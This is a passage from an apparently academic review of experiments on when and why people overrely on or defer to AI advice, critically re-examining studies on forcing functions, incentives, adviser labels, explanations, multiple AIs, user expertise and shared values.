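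Wolczynski and colleagues argue that burden accounts for the two groups' different reactions, but by their own estimates it seems to explain only a small part. Withholding advice raised acceptance among self-rated experts by about 15 percentage points, and they attribute 2.3 of those points to lower burden. They also report that withholding advice had almost no effect after they allowed for burden, but that estimate is an average over all participants. Because the experts and the others reacted in opposite directions, their reactions could largely cancel out in the average even if burden explained neither.

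Rejecting the advice may also have made it seem burdensome, rather than the reverse, because participants rated the burden after they had made all their decisions. And where one group received no advice, the other received a recommendation to pick the alternative good option, which often contradicted an answer that was already fine. These needless contradictions may have tired people more than the amount of advice did. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who met more disagreement later accepted less advice, but that check did not cover burden.

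The experiment can't show overreliance because the advice on the last two decisions always pointed to a good option, so accepting more of it did no harm. An AI that withholds advice could also create the problem seen in the prescribing experiment, if users take the absence of advice as approval of their own answer. In this study, the absence of advice didn't indicate whether the user's answer was good, because the researchers chose at random which decisions came without it.

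### Forcing people to think

Making advice easier to check helps people who are willing to check it. Some designers have instead tried to get everyone to think about the problem, using features called cognitive forcing functions. These interrupt people as they make a decision so that they can't accept an answer automatically. Doctors already use versions of them, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis.

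Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these features with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both choices and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

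Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with its stated confidence. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing them. Buçinca and colleagues treated these three designs as forcing functions and combined them in the main analysis. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice straight away | Forcing functions |
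|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people who used them still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Wrong advice cut accuracy from 49 to 8 per cent, and the forcing functions recovered a little less than half of that loss. For the complete decision, which also included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

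Forcing functions did not improve accuracy over all the questions, either. The AI was right on three quarters of them, and the figures imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 72 per cent of those with immediate advice ((0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75) and about 67 per cent with forcing functions. So people seem to have lost as much accuracy by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

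Thinking more didn't make the task feel harder. Participants rated its difficulty at 2.84 out of 5 with forcing functions, 2.86 with immediate advice and 3.66 with no AI, though they found the forcing functions more complex to use. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design based on users' preferences could easily pick one that increased overreliance.

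Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much people enjoy thinking hard, and found that forcing functions mainly helped people who scored high on it. Overreliance when choosing an ingredient fell from 77 to 57 per cent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 per cent among low scorers, and the second change wasn't significant. But the groups were too small to show a reliable difference between these two falls, and both groups chose the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing functions. High scorers also followed more of the wrong advice to begin with, largely because low scorers more often made some other mistake. The evidence for a difference is stronger for the complete decision, where correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent among high scorers and from 3 to 6 per cent among low scorers.

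In face matching too, reducing one kind of error increased another. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly. In one experiment, participants saw the AI's verdict from the start for some decisions, and for others only if they had first given the opposite answer. They were less likely to follow the later advice, even when it was correct, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

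With such an accurate AI, a general reluctance to follow advice causes more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose a person judges 1,000 pairs and would get 80 per cent right alone, and that their errors are independent of the AI's. The two disagree on 245 pairs, of which the AI gets 185 right and 60 wrong. If a new display makes the person follow the AI 10 percentage points less often whenever they disagree, it prevents 6 mistakes and causes about 18. An experiment could easily miss a net increase of about 12 mistakes. The same display would help if the AI were wrong more often than right when the two disagreed.

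Letting people choose when to see advice doesn't reliably make them more critical of it. Kokje and colleagues found that people followed the AI's verdict more often when they had asked for it, probably in part because they asked about the pairs of faces they found difficult. When they could ask instead for a score showing how similar the faces were, they followed the AI less often than when the score was shown from the start.

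Forcing functions may work better if they direct attention to a particular weakness. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks, such as summarising a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready to use, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, and a third answered both. A comparison group went straight to the draft.

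The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. Adding the "what if" questions brought no further benefit and may have made things worse, which suggests that the amount of thinking people do is not all that matters. For example, a plan to summarise product reviews might assume that every review is about the same model. Someone who notices that assumption knows what to look for in the draft, whereas imagining a different plan may not reveal anything wrong with this one. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

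Forcing functions are little help in explaining why people defer, because they make people stop and think whatever their reason for skipping a check. Someone who wanted to save effort might then notice a mistake, and so might someone who skipped the check because the AI seemed like an expert. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two reasons work together, and that people avoid the effort of judging each explanation by forming a general opinion of how competent the AI is and acting on it.

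### Paying for accuracy and raising the stakes

Paying people is a better way to test whether they defer to save effort or because they think the AI knows better than they do. Payment should make them check more only if they had been saving effort.

In another of their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people 1 cent for each hard maze they got right in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher rate reduced the odds of following a wrong suggestion to about 0.39 times the odds at the lower rate (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.66). If people followed half of the wrong suggestions at the 1-cent rate, they would follow about 28 per cent at the 50-cent rate. Highlighting the AI's path had a larger effect than the extra pay, with an odds ratio of about 0.08.

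This is good evidence that people were saving effort, because they got no feedback in the main part of the experiment and so had no new reason to doubt the AI when the rate changed. Beliefs about the AI may still have mattered. Each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate, and some may have followed them at either rate because they trusted the AI.

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback in their Study 3, which used the same kind of puzzles and sometimes-wrong chatbot as their deadline experiment. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

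| When people consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers, though they still accepted more than half of them. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they didn't simply become suspicious of it.

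The checking rule shows why this result can't separate laziness from misplaced trust. Suppose a participant values a right answer at 5 cents for the satisfaction alone, thinks the chatbot is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and would catch 60 per cent of its errors by checking. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.3 cents to her. If a check must be worth at least 1 cent to justify the effort, she doesn't check. A 20-cent bonus for a right answer raises the value of a check to 0.1 × 0.6 × 25 = 1.5 cents, so she starts checking. Without a bonus, feedback that taught her the chatbot was wrong half the time would raise it to the same amount, 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5 cents. Her behaviour would change in the same way whether she had been saving effort or had overrated the chatbot.

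Shaw and Nave argue that if people deferred only because they thought the AI was accurate, feedback should greatly reduce deference, so the deference that remained must have another cause. But people had little chance to learn from the feedback. The published standard error implies that the 238 people who got feedback consulted the chatbot about 390 times when it was wrong, or fewer than two times each on average. Nobody could have learned from the chatbot's first mistake until after deciding whether to accept it.

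Some of the improvement probably came from extra effort. On the one question that everyone had to answer without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2 per cent with the bonus and feedback and 42.4 per cent without. Distrust of the chatbot can't explain that difference, although feedback may have warned people that the puzzles were trickier than they looked. An experiment would need four groups to separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback: bonus alone, feedback alone, both and neither. Shaw and Nave could also use their existing data to compare how often people in the two conditions rejected the first wrong answer they saw, before feedback had exposed any of the chatbot's mistakes.

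Higher stakes don't always reduce overreliance on AI. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional bone disease from images of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants expected a bonus of up to £1.50. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was up to £4.50, but participants needed much higher accuracy to keep it.

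The high-stakes group took longer over decisions made with the AI's help but were no more accurate. They also overrelied more on the AI, though the difference was only just significant (r = 0.27). A related measure, how often people kept a right answer after wrong advice, had the same effect size but fell just short of significance (33 per cent in the high-stakes group and 42 per cent in the other, p = 0.054). The evidence on time is also weaker than Johnson suggests. He describes the difference as significant, but a difference of the size he reports (d = 0.44) between groups of 24 and 28 people would normally give a p-value of about 0.12.

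Copying every answer from the AI would have given the high-stakes group 70 per cent accuracy, and they expected to lose their whole bonus below 75 per cent. The low-stakes group could have done the same and still kept part of theirs. Participants could have roughly estimated the AI's accuracy from the 20 practice images, because they saw the correct diagnoses and the AI was right on 14. If higher stakes did make participants defer more, they weren't doing it to maximise their pay.

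Johnson's estimates suggest that when stakes were high, taking longer made people neither more nor less likely to resist wrong advice. When stakes were low, the odds of keeping a right answer after wrong advice rose by a factor of 3.09 for each standard deviation of extra time. High stakes multiplied that factor by 0.32, which leaves 3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99, or almost no change in the odds. Johnson draws a stronger conclusion, that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

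The high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake, since both groups gave the task the same median importance rating, the highest on the scale. They also reported the same median trust in the AI, so there is no sign that higher stakes made it seem more expert. Johnson suggests that the images were too complex for people to confirm their own judgement, so they relied on the AI's. Participants in the maze task could, with effort, trace a path to see whether it reached the exit, but those who looked at a creature for another minute might still not have known whether it was ill.

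## Experiments on the perceived expertise of the adviser and of the user

When people can't check an answer themselves, they may judge it by its source. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only how the adviser is labelled.

### The same number from people or from an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) varied how they described the source of advice in several experiments. In the first, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and could then revise their guess. Some read that the figure was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. Other participants predicted the chart positions of songs, or how much one stranger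 would like another.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's weight, average of many people | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 | about 0.76 |
| Attraction between strangers | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Man's weight, one other person | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

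The figure of 0.76 is derived from the published test statistic. Another 52 people could choose their adviser for the photograph, and 39 picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. The researchers wrongly expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14 on average.

Participants gave the average of 275 people's forecasts a weight of only 0.21, and calling it an algorithm's estimate brought them closer to the best weight. If the forecasters' errors are independent, the average is far more accurate than one person's forecast, and the best weight on it is above 0.99. Errors that everyone makes hardly change this, because the participant's own forecast probably contains them too.

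According to the formula in the first section, a weight of 0.45 is best if the adviser's error variance is 1.2 times one's own, and a weight of 0.30 if it is 2.3 times one's own. On average, then, people seem to have believed that even the algorithm was slightly less accurate than they were. Some may still have deferred completely, since individual weights varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.37).

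Participants who were better with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's estimate (r = 0.21), but not to the estimate from people. If the label "algorithm" worked by impressing people who don't understand mathematics, participants who were worse with numbers should have given the algorithm's estimate more weight. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer (42 per cent) involved mathematics, equations or calculation. People who now think of a chatbot when they read "AI" may respond differently.

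### Why other experiments found the opposite

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between an algorithm's forecast and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Participants who hadn't seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than the human forecast. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was still more accurate on average than a person, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes. As Logg and colleagues point out, this finding is narrower than the general distrust of algorithms that the paper is often cited as showing.

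Someone who expects an algorithm to be nearly perfect learns a lot from seeing it make one mistake, while a mistake by a person is no surprise. That would explain why people react more harshly to an algorithm's mistakes, even if they have no general dislike of machines. But it doesn't make the reaction sensible, because the reaction ignores which of the two is wrong more often. People may also think that a person will learn from a mistake and an algorithm won't. *Who is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021) cites earlier work in which aversion to algorithms weakened when people believed that the algorithm could learn.

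Hou and Jung suspected that much of the conflict between studies came from how researchers had described the human adviser. In studies that found algorithm aversion, the human was often a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person". In studies that found appreciation, such as Logg and colleagues', the human advisers were usually other participants. In a set of experiments on moral decisions, Bigman and Gray found aversion until the ninth, in which a doctor had a 75 per cent success rate and a computer system 95 per cent.

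In three experiments of their own, Hou and Jung changed only the descriptions of the two advisers. People followed the algorithm more with one pair of descriptions and the human more with another. In a statistical analysis, differences in how competent the advisers seemed accounted for the results. The experiments are good evidence that descriptions can reverse people's preference, but weaker evidence that they do so through perceived competence, because a description can also change other beliefs. For example, participants in another of Bigman and Gray's experiments read that the computer was totally lacking in emotional compassion, which describes its concern for others as much as its knowledge.

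The earlier studies don't all fit the pattern either. In one, people preferred a financial expert to a statistical model even though both were described as making good stock price predictions. In another, they preferred "a human driver" to a computer program, although the phrase doesn't suggest unusual skill. Perceived competence seems to explain much, but not all, of the disagreement between studies.

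How expert people think an algorithm is also depends on the task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave 436 Americans four kinds of yes/no question, with identical advice labelled as coming from either "AI" or people. Participants were told that the adviser was 80 per cent accurate in both cases. They answered on a sliding scale that showed how sure they were, and the table shows the share of answers they changed noticeably after seeing the advice.

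| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Changed answer, human label | Changed answer, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income from census details | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm in online posts | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The label effect reversed for sarcasm, the only task at which people expected humans to do better than AI. Across the tasks, the odds of changing an answer rose by about 28 per cent for each one-standard-deviation increase in people's belief that their type of adviser, human or AI, was the better one. Among people who changed their answers, the label made little difference to the size of the change. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use it, and that beliefs about the adviser affect only the first decision.

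Perceived expertise can explain this reversal, but a general preference for machines can't. In the painting task, however, the link with belief disappeared when the researchers changed the adviser's stated accuracy to 65 per cent, and reversed when they changed it to 95 per cent. Most participants also stated their belief after finishing the questions, so their experience with the advice could have shaped it. The researchers found no systematic shift, though, in a smaller group whom they asked both before and after.

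### Choosing a product that is plainly worse

Banker and Khetani (2019) tested bad advice in five experiments, most about shopping, whereas Logg and colleagues gave people excellent advice. In the first experiment, 157 students described their habits to a recommender system and then chose one of six portable chargers. The system's recommendations did not depend on these descriptions. For some students, it recommended chargers that were identical to others on the screen except for a higher price or a lower capacity.

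Of the students who saw these bad recommendations, 49 per cent chose an inferior charger, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw no recommendations. In a second experiment, 143 people chose headphones and had a chance of receiving the pair they picked. Some made a first choice before the recommendation appeared, and 38 per cent of them switched to another pair after a bad recommendation. Looking at every option beforehand did not clearly reduce the influence of bad recommendations.

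Banker and Khetani attribute this to a belief that algorithms know more than consumers do. They argue for this partly by ruling out the effort of choosing as the explanation. In a third experiment with 533 people, they described each charger by either two features or nine. Participants took 42 seconds on average with two features and 80 seconds with nine, but bad recommendations harmed their choices to a similar degree in both groups. They conclude that people can depend too much on algorithms even when the choice takes little effort.

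This doesn't rule out satisficing. A recommended charger that costs slightly too much still works, and someone who stops at the first acceptable option never compares it with the better one beside it, however few features there are. People also rated the choice with nine features as only slightly harder (3.16 instead of 2.85). The experiment gives a reason to doubt that they carefully weighed the effort of comparing chargers, but they may have been saving effort in both groups.

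Only the fourth experiment changed beliefs about expertise directly. Its 120 participants imagined that they had injured a muscle and had to choose one of five treatments. Some first compared every pair of treatments, which was meant to make them feel more expert. Participants were told either that the recommendation system was highly developed or that it was in early testing. The system recommended a physician and a more expensive physiotherapist, and Banker and Khetani counted the physiotherapist as the inferior choice.

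| | Highly developed system | System in early testing |
|---|---|---|
| Took either recommendation, no practice | 76% | 50% |
| Took either recommendation, after comparing pairs | 52% | 64% |
| Chose the physiotherapist, no practice | 21% | 4% |
| Chose the physiotherapist, after comparing pairs | 3% | 7% |

People without practice followed the "developed" system more, as the expertise account predicts, while those who had compared the treatments showed no such preference. The evidence that they followed its *bad* advice more is weak. The percentages correspond to seven people out of 33 and one out of 28. Banker and Khetani report a significant difference (p = 0.031), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p ≈ 0.06. Comparing ten pairs of treatments makes people feel expert, but it also gives them an answer of their own before the recommendation appears.

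The other evidence that people believed in the system's expertise is indirect. People who chose inferior products were less confident in their choices, but they reported their confidence afterwards and may have sensed that they had chosen badly. In the fifth experiment, 200 people shopped on either an ordinary or a suspicious-looking website, and some first read an article about misinformation. On the suspicious site, the article cut inferior choices from 35 to 18 per cent. It had no significant effect on the ordinary site, which people rated as more expert. Warnings may therefore have the least effect when people trust the system most, though the article could also have worked by making people more attentive.

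### Setting one's own assessment aside

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, studied something closer to deference in the philosophers' sense, in which an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons. Participants faced an uncertain situation with money at stake for themselves and others. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people follow it too much, even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off, and sometimes other people too.

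People can be right to follow advice that contradicts their own assessment. Suppose a person is right on 60 per cent of yes/no questions and an AI on 80 per cent, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right about 73 per cent of the time (0.32 / 0.44), so the person should usually accept its answer. The finding by Klingbeil and colleagues is more troubling because participants also had information that counted against the advice, and following the advice cost them money.

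It is also harder to explain by haste or laziness why people would abandon a view they have already formed, because they have already done the work of forming it. Deferring may still save them the effort of reconciling their view with the advice, but a belief that the AI knows better is the simpler explanation.

### Written reasons and human faces

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and these may make the models look more expert, just as strong arguments made the author look more expert in the persuasion experiment. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasons but kept the model's verdicts the same. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They saw GPT-4's verdict by itself, with a written explanation, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The verdict was right in 16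 of every 20 cases.

| When the AI was wrong, share of answers that were also wrong | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict, highlighting and written reasons | 72% | 84% |

Written reasons raised overreliance by about 6 percentage points on average (p = 0.004), but highlighting had no significant effect. People also rejected less of the good advice when they could read the reasons, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. They seem to have become more willing to follow the AI without becoming better at judging its advice.

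People overrelied on the AI when it gave written reasons, even though they took longer over each case. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on a case with the verdict alone and 10 with reasons, and lay people spent about 7 and 12. If people followed the AI only because they hadn't examined the case, the extra time should have reduced their overreliance. The result fits the idea that fluent reasons make an adviser seem competent, but it doesn't prove it. People may have weighed the reasons and found them convincing, in which case they overrelied without deferring. An experiment could separate these explanations by attaching reasons that sound equally expert but don't support the verdict.

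The table also shows that people often erred on the same cases as the AI. Slightly more than half of the answers to these cases were wrong even without an AI, so the verdict by itself raised the share of wrong answers by only 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people.

Making an AI seem more human doesn't necessarily make people more likely to follow its advice. In the 2026 study *More Isn't Always Better* by Tsuchiya and Baba, some participants got advice from three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style, and others got it from three plain ones. People noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how often they switched to the AIs' answer.

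### Agreement among several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment mainly tested whether people give in to several AIs more readily than to one. In the main study, 260 people predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Each person answered 50 questions on one of these subjects, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right on exactly 70 per cent of the questions, and people were right on about 64 per cent before they saw any advice.

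Adding AIs didn't consistently make people switch more often. Agreement between the AIs mattered much more. With three AIs, the results were:

| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: all agreed / one dissented | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all agreed / one dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
| Second date | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

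When a unanimous panel was wrong, people abandoned most of their correct answers. Yet unanimity is good evidence when the advisers' errors are independent. If a person is right 64 per cent of the time and a single AI is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI should be right in about 57 per cent of their disagreements. When three such AIs all disagree with the person, the figure rises to about 88 per cent if their errors are independent, but stays at about 57 per cent if they are effectively copies of one another.

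Participants had no good way to tell which case they were in. The AIs in this experiment were simple statistical models, with a language model writing their explanations. The models were built from the same data, so their errors probably overlapped. Someone who asks several chatbots the same question has a similar problem, because the chatbots may have been trained on much of the same text. People can therefore be right to treat agreement as evidence and still give it too much weight.

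Psychologists distinguish people who go along with a group because they think it knows better from those who do so to avoid standing out. Tsuchiya and Baba found signs of both. In two groups, people who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves switched more often, and in another, people who felt pressure from it did. These three correlations were the significant ones out of 18, and chance alone would produce about one. Average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those of the AI's intelligence were between 2.7 and 4.0. These ratings favour the first explanation, and some participants said they had treated the majority as more likely to be right.

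People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one when predicting income (74 per cent instead of 71) and dating (68 instead of 64), but advice from five didn't improve accuracy further. When five AIs split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on any task. A single dissenter among five made people less likely to change their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, so showing users where systems disagree may protect some of their right answers, but it also makes them reject more good advice.

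### What the user knows

People who think of themselves as experts generally defer less to algorithmic advice, as we would expect if people defer because the algorithm seems more expert than they are. The tutors in the study by Chen and colleagues followed fewer of the AI's incorrect verdicts than lay people did, but they also overrode more of its correct ones. Across all conditions, the tutors were right in 71 per cent of cases and lay people in 75 per cent. Either group could have reached 80 per cent by always following the AI.

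The tutors' resistance doesn't seem to have come from greater skill at the task, because they were right in 70 per cent of cases without the AI, and lay people in 71 per cent. Greater confidence in their own judgement may explain it instead. But the tutors were 17 years younger on average, and the researchers recruited the two groups in different ways, so professional training may not be the cause.

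Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. The self-rated financial experts described in the previous section also rejected more advice than other participants, although all of it was good.

The adviser's label may matter less to professionals. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy a skin lesion, and gave them a trained model's advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Under each label, the dermatologists changed 30 per cent of their answers, and the advice raised their accuracy by about 6 points. More experienced dermatologists changed fewer answers. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest label effect, and an anonymous human adviser is a poor substitute for a colleague whose skill a doctor knows.

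Experts may also judge what a machine can know about a particular question. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues studied experts who evaluated investments. An AI's advice to invest didn't significantly sway them. They thought that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't easily write down, and that an AI couldn't use it properly. The advice prompted them to examine the investment themselves, and they often reached a different conclusion. They were more willing to accept an AI's advice not to invest, and didn't show this asymmetry with human advice.

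These experts credited the AI with some kinds of knowledge but not others, which a novice can hardly do. Experience could therefore make people better at using advice but less willing to take it. Allen and Choudhury (2022) argue on these grounds in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that people with moderate experience should do best with an algorithm's help.

### Why harder tasks don't settle the matter

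Giving people harder questions can't by itself show whether they defer to a machine's expertise, because they might also rely on its advice more to save effort or because they have correctly calculated that they should. A harder question usually takes more work to answer, so a person who only wants to save effort will follow the advice more often. Harder questions also tend to increase people's errors, which makes the advice worth more weight. Suppose an algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on every question, while the standard deviation of a person's errors rises from 2 on easy questions to 4 on hard ones. The best weight on the algorithm's advice then rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

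In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, how hard people said the task was had no clear link with how much they relied on either adviser. A person who finds a task hard may assume that it is hard for the algorithm too, in which case neither adviser gains an advantage.

Researchers would do better to separate tasks that are hard because they take effort from tasks that are hard because they require knowledge. Counting the dots on a crowded page is tedious, but almost anyone can do it correctly with enough time. If people follow a machine more as the number of dots grows, they are probably saving effort. But someone who doesn't know the year of an obscure treaty can't work it out by trying harder. If people without access to reference books follow a machine more as the treaties become more obscure, saving effort can't easily explain it. They must think the machine is more likely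 to know, or at least that their own guess is worthless.

### Authority or a reasonable estimate

The label given to an adviser can affect how far people follow its advice in two ways. It may change how accurate they think the adviser is, while they still weigh the advice against their own view. Or it may lead them to treat the adviser as an authority and drop their own view altogether. Most label experiments report only the average change in how far people follow the advice, and either effect could produce the same average.

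An experiment could distinguish them by also varying how much participants know. Suppose everyone estimates the average of a large set of numbers, some after seeing a small sample from it and others after seeing a larger one. Suppose also that the error variance of their estimates is 4 with the small sample and 1 with the larger one, and that the adviser's error variance is 1. The weight participants give the advice should then depend on what they believe.

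| What the participant does | Weight with the small sample | Weight with the large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the adviser's accuracy correctly | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thinks the adviser's error variance is 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Treats the adviser as an authority | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People who overrate the adviser give its advice too much weight, but less when they have better evidence of their own, whereas people who treat it as an authority copy it regardless of their own evidence. The researchers would also need to ask participants to estimate the adviser's accuracy and their own, since a person could move from the first row to the second simply because an "AI" label came with an exaggerated reputation.

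Existing results suggest that most people weigh advice at least to some extent. In the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the odds that people changed their first answer fell by about 44 per cent for each standard deviation increase in their confidence in it. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because someone already at the end of the scale can't move further when the advice agrees. The average weights given to advice in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, all 0.50 or lower, also look more like cautious weighing than complete deference. Participants in the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues who followed an AI against their own assessment fit this description less well.

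The proposed experiment would work only with a moderately accurate adviser. If participants believed the adviser's error variance was 0.01, they should give its advice a weight of at least 0.99 with either sample, and their behaviour would be almost impossible to distinguish from deference to an authority.

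## Experiments on shared values

If people defer to advisers who seem to share their goals, the same advice should persuade them more when it comes from a system with similar values. Researchers have mostly tested the weaker claim that people say they trust such a system more. A few experiments have recorded what people do with its advice, and shared values explain those results less easily than the trust ratings.

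### What people say they trust

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, asked 89 people to imagine rescuing a hostage with advice from software agents. Participants first completed a questionnaire that ranked ten values, such as security and achievement, by their importance to each person. They then met five agents, each of which promoted a different pair of values from that ranking, from the top two to the bottom two. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but they added different remarks. An agent that promoted security, for example, told the participant to hand the kidnapper to the police.

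The plan failed because participants thought the agents built on their middling values were more like them than the agent built on their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues dropped the planned ranking and instead compared how similar each agent seemed with how much participants said they trusted it. The correlation was 0.46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust. But participants rated similarity and trust one after the other, so someone who simply liked an agent's remarks could have given it high marks for both. When participants chose an agent to take into the building, more than 72 per cent picked the one they had rated highest. They made that choice in an imaginary rescue, straight after rating the agents, so it is weak evidence of whether they would follow its advice.

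Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire didn't capture which values mattered in the situation. Someone may care a great deal about self-direction in general but very little during a hostage rescue, when security matters more. This fits the theory of social trust, in which trust depends only on sharing the values that seem important in the situation. A computer simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) also suggests that the situation matters. A mismatch between a person's priorities and a robot's reduced trust a little when the threat was low but a lot when it was high. Even a close match could be a problem, because if both were extremely averse to risk, the robot's caution looked excessive whenever there was little danger.

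Engineers had linked trust in AI to its perceived ability and integrity. In *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust in artificial intelligence*, Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi (2018) asked whether trust also depends on the AI sharing a patient's view of treatment. They then studied self-driving cars in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*. Participants in these experiments read about a dilemma like the trolley problem and said what they would want done. Next, they read about a car that made either the same choice or the opposite one, and answered three questions about how much they trusted it.

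In early results, people who wanted the car to save the greater number trusted it more when it did so, but people who objected to deliberately harming anyone did not trust it significantly more when its choice matched their view. In a follow-up with 609 people, a match increased trust in both groups. People who objected to deliberate harm had also trusted a car less than a human driver who did the same thing. The follow-up suggests this was because participants thought the car couldn't feel sympathy for the victims. So an adviser can reach the conclusion a person wants and still seem not to care about the right things.

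People's own moral views may also affect their trust in any car. *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* reports an experiment with 200 people in which those who favoured the greater good trusted autonomous vehicles more than those who objected to deliberate harm. Researchers who compare participants whose moral views match the car's with participants whose views don't therefore need similar numbers of both kinds of people in each group.

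In the car experiments, sharing a value meant making the same decision in the same dilemma. The second experiment in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) avoided equating the two. It showed 116 people charts comparing their own values with those of two advisers, one with similar values and one without. The advisers were AI systems for half the participants and people for the other half. Participants imagined decisions in finance, health care and human resources, chose which adviser's advice they would rather adopt, and said how certain they were.

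Participants preferred the adviser whose values were more like their own, by 1.63 standard deviations for AI advisers and 1.60 for people. In Li and Xu's first experiment, where 145 participants learned about the advisers' values only from their statements on social issues, the preference was 0.85 standard deviations for AI advisers and 0.92 for people.

Li and Xu's question format probably inflated these effects. Participants had to choose between two advisers who differed only in their values, so even someone who cared very little about values had no other basis for choosing. If every participant had picked the similar adviser with the lowest possible certainty, the scores wouldn't have varied, and the standardised effect would have been infinite. A better test would show each person only one adviser and record whether they took its advice.

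Participants preferred the similar adviser even on questions of fact, much as the students judging the risk of hang-gliding did. On questions of value, similarity mattered less for AI advisers than for human ones (p = 0.015). Li and Xu suggest that such questions remind people that an AI has no values of its own. If so, the value account may be weakest for AI advice on questions of value, where it should matter most.

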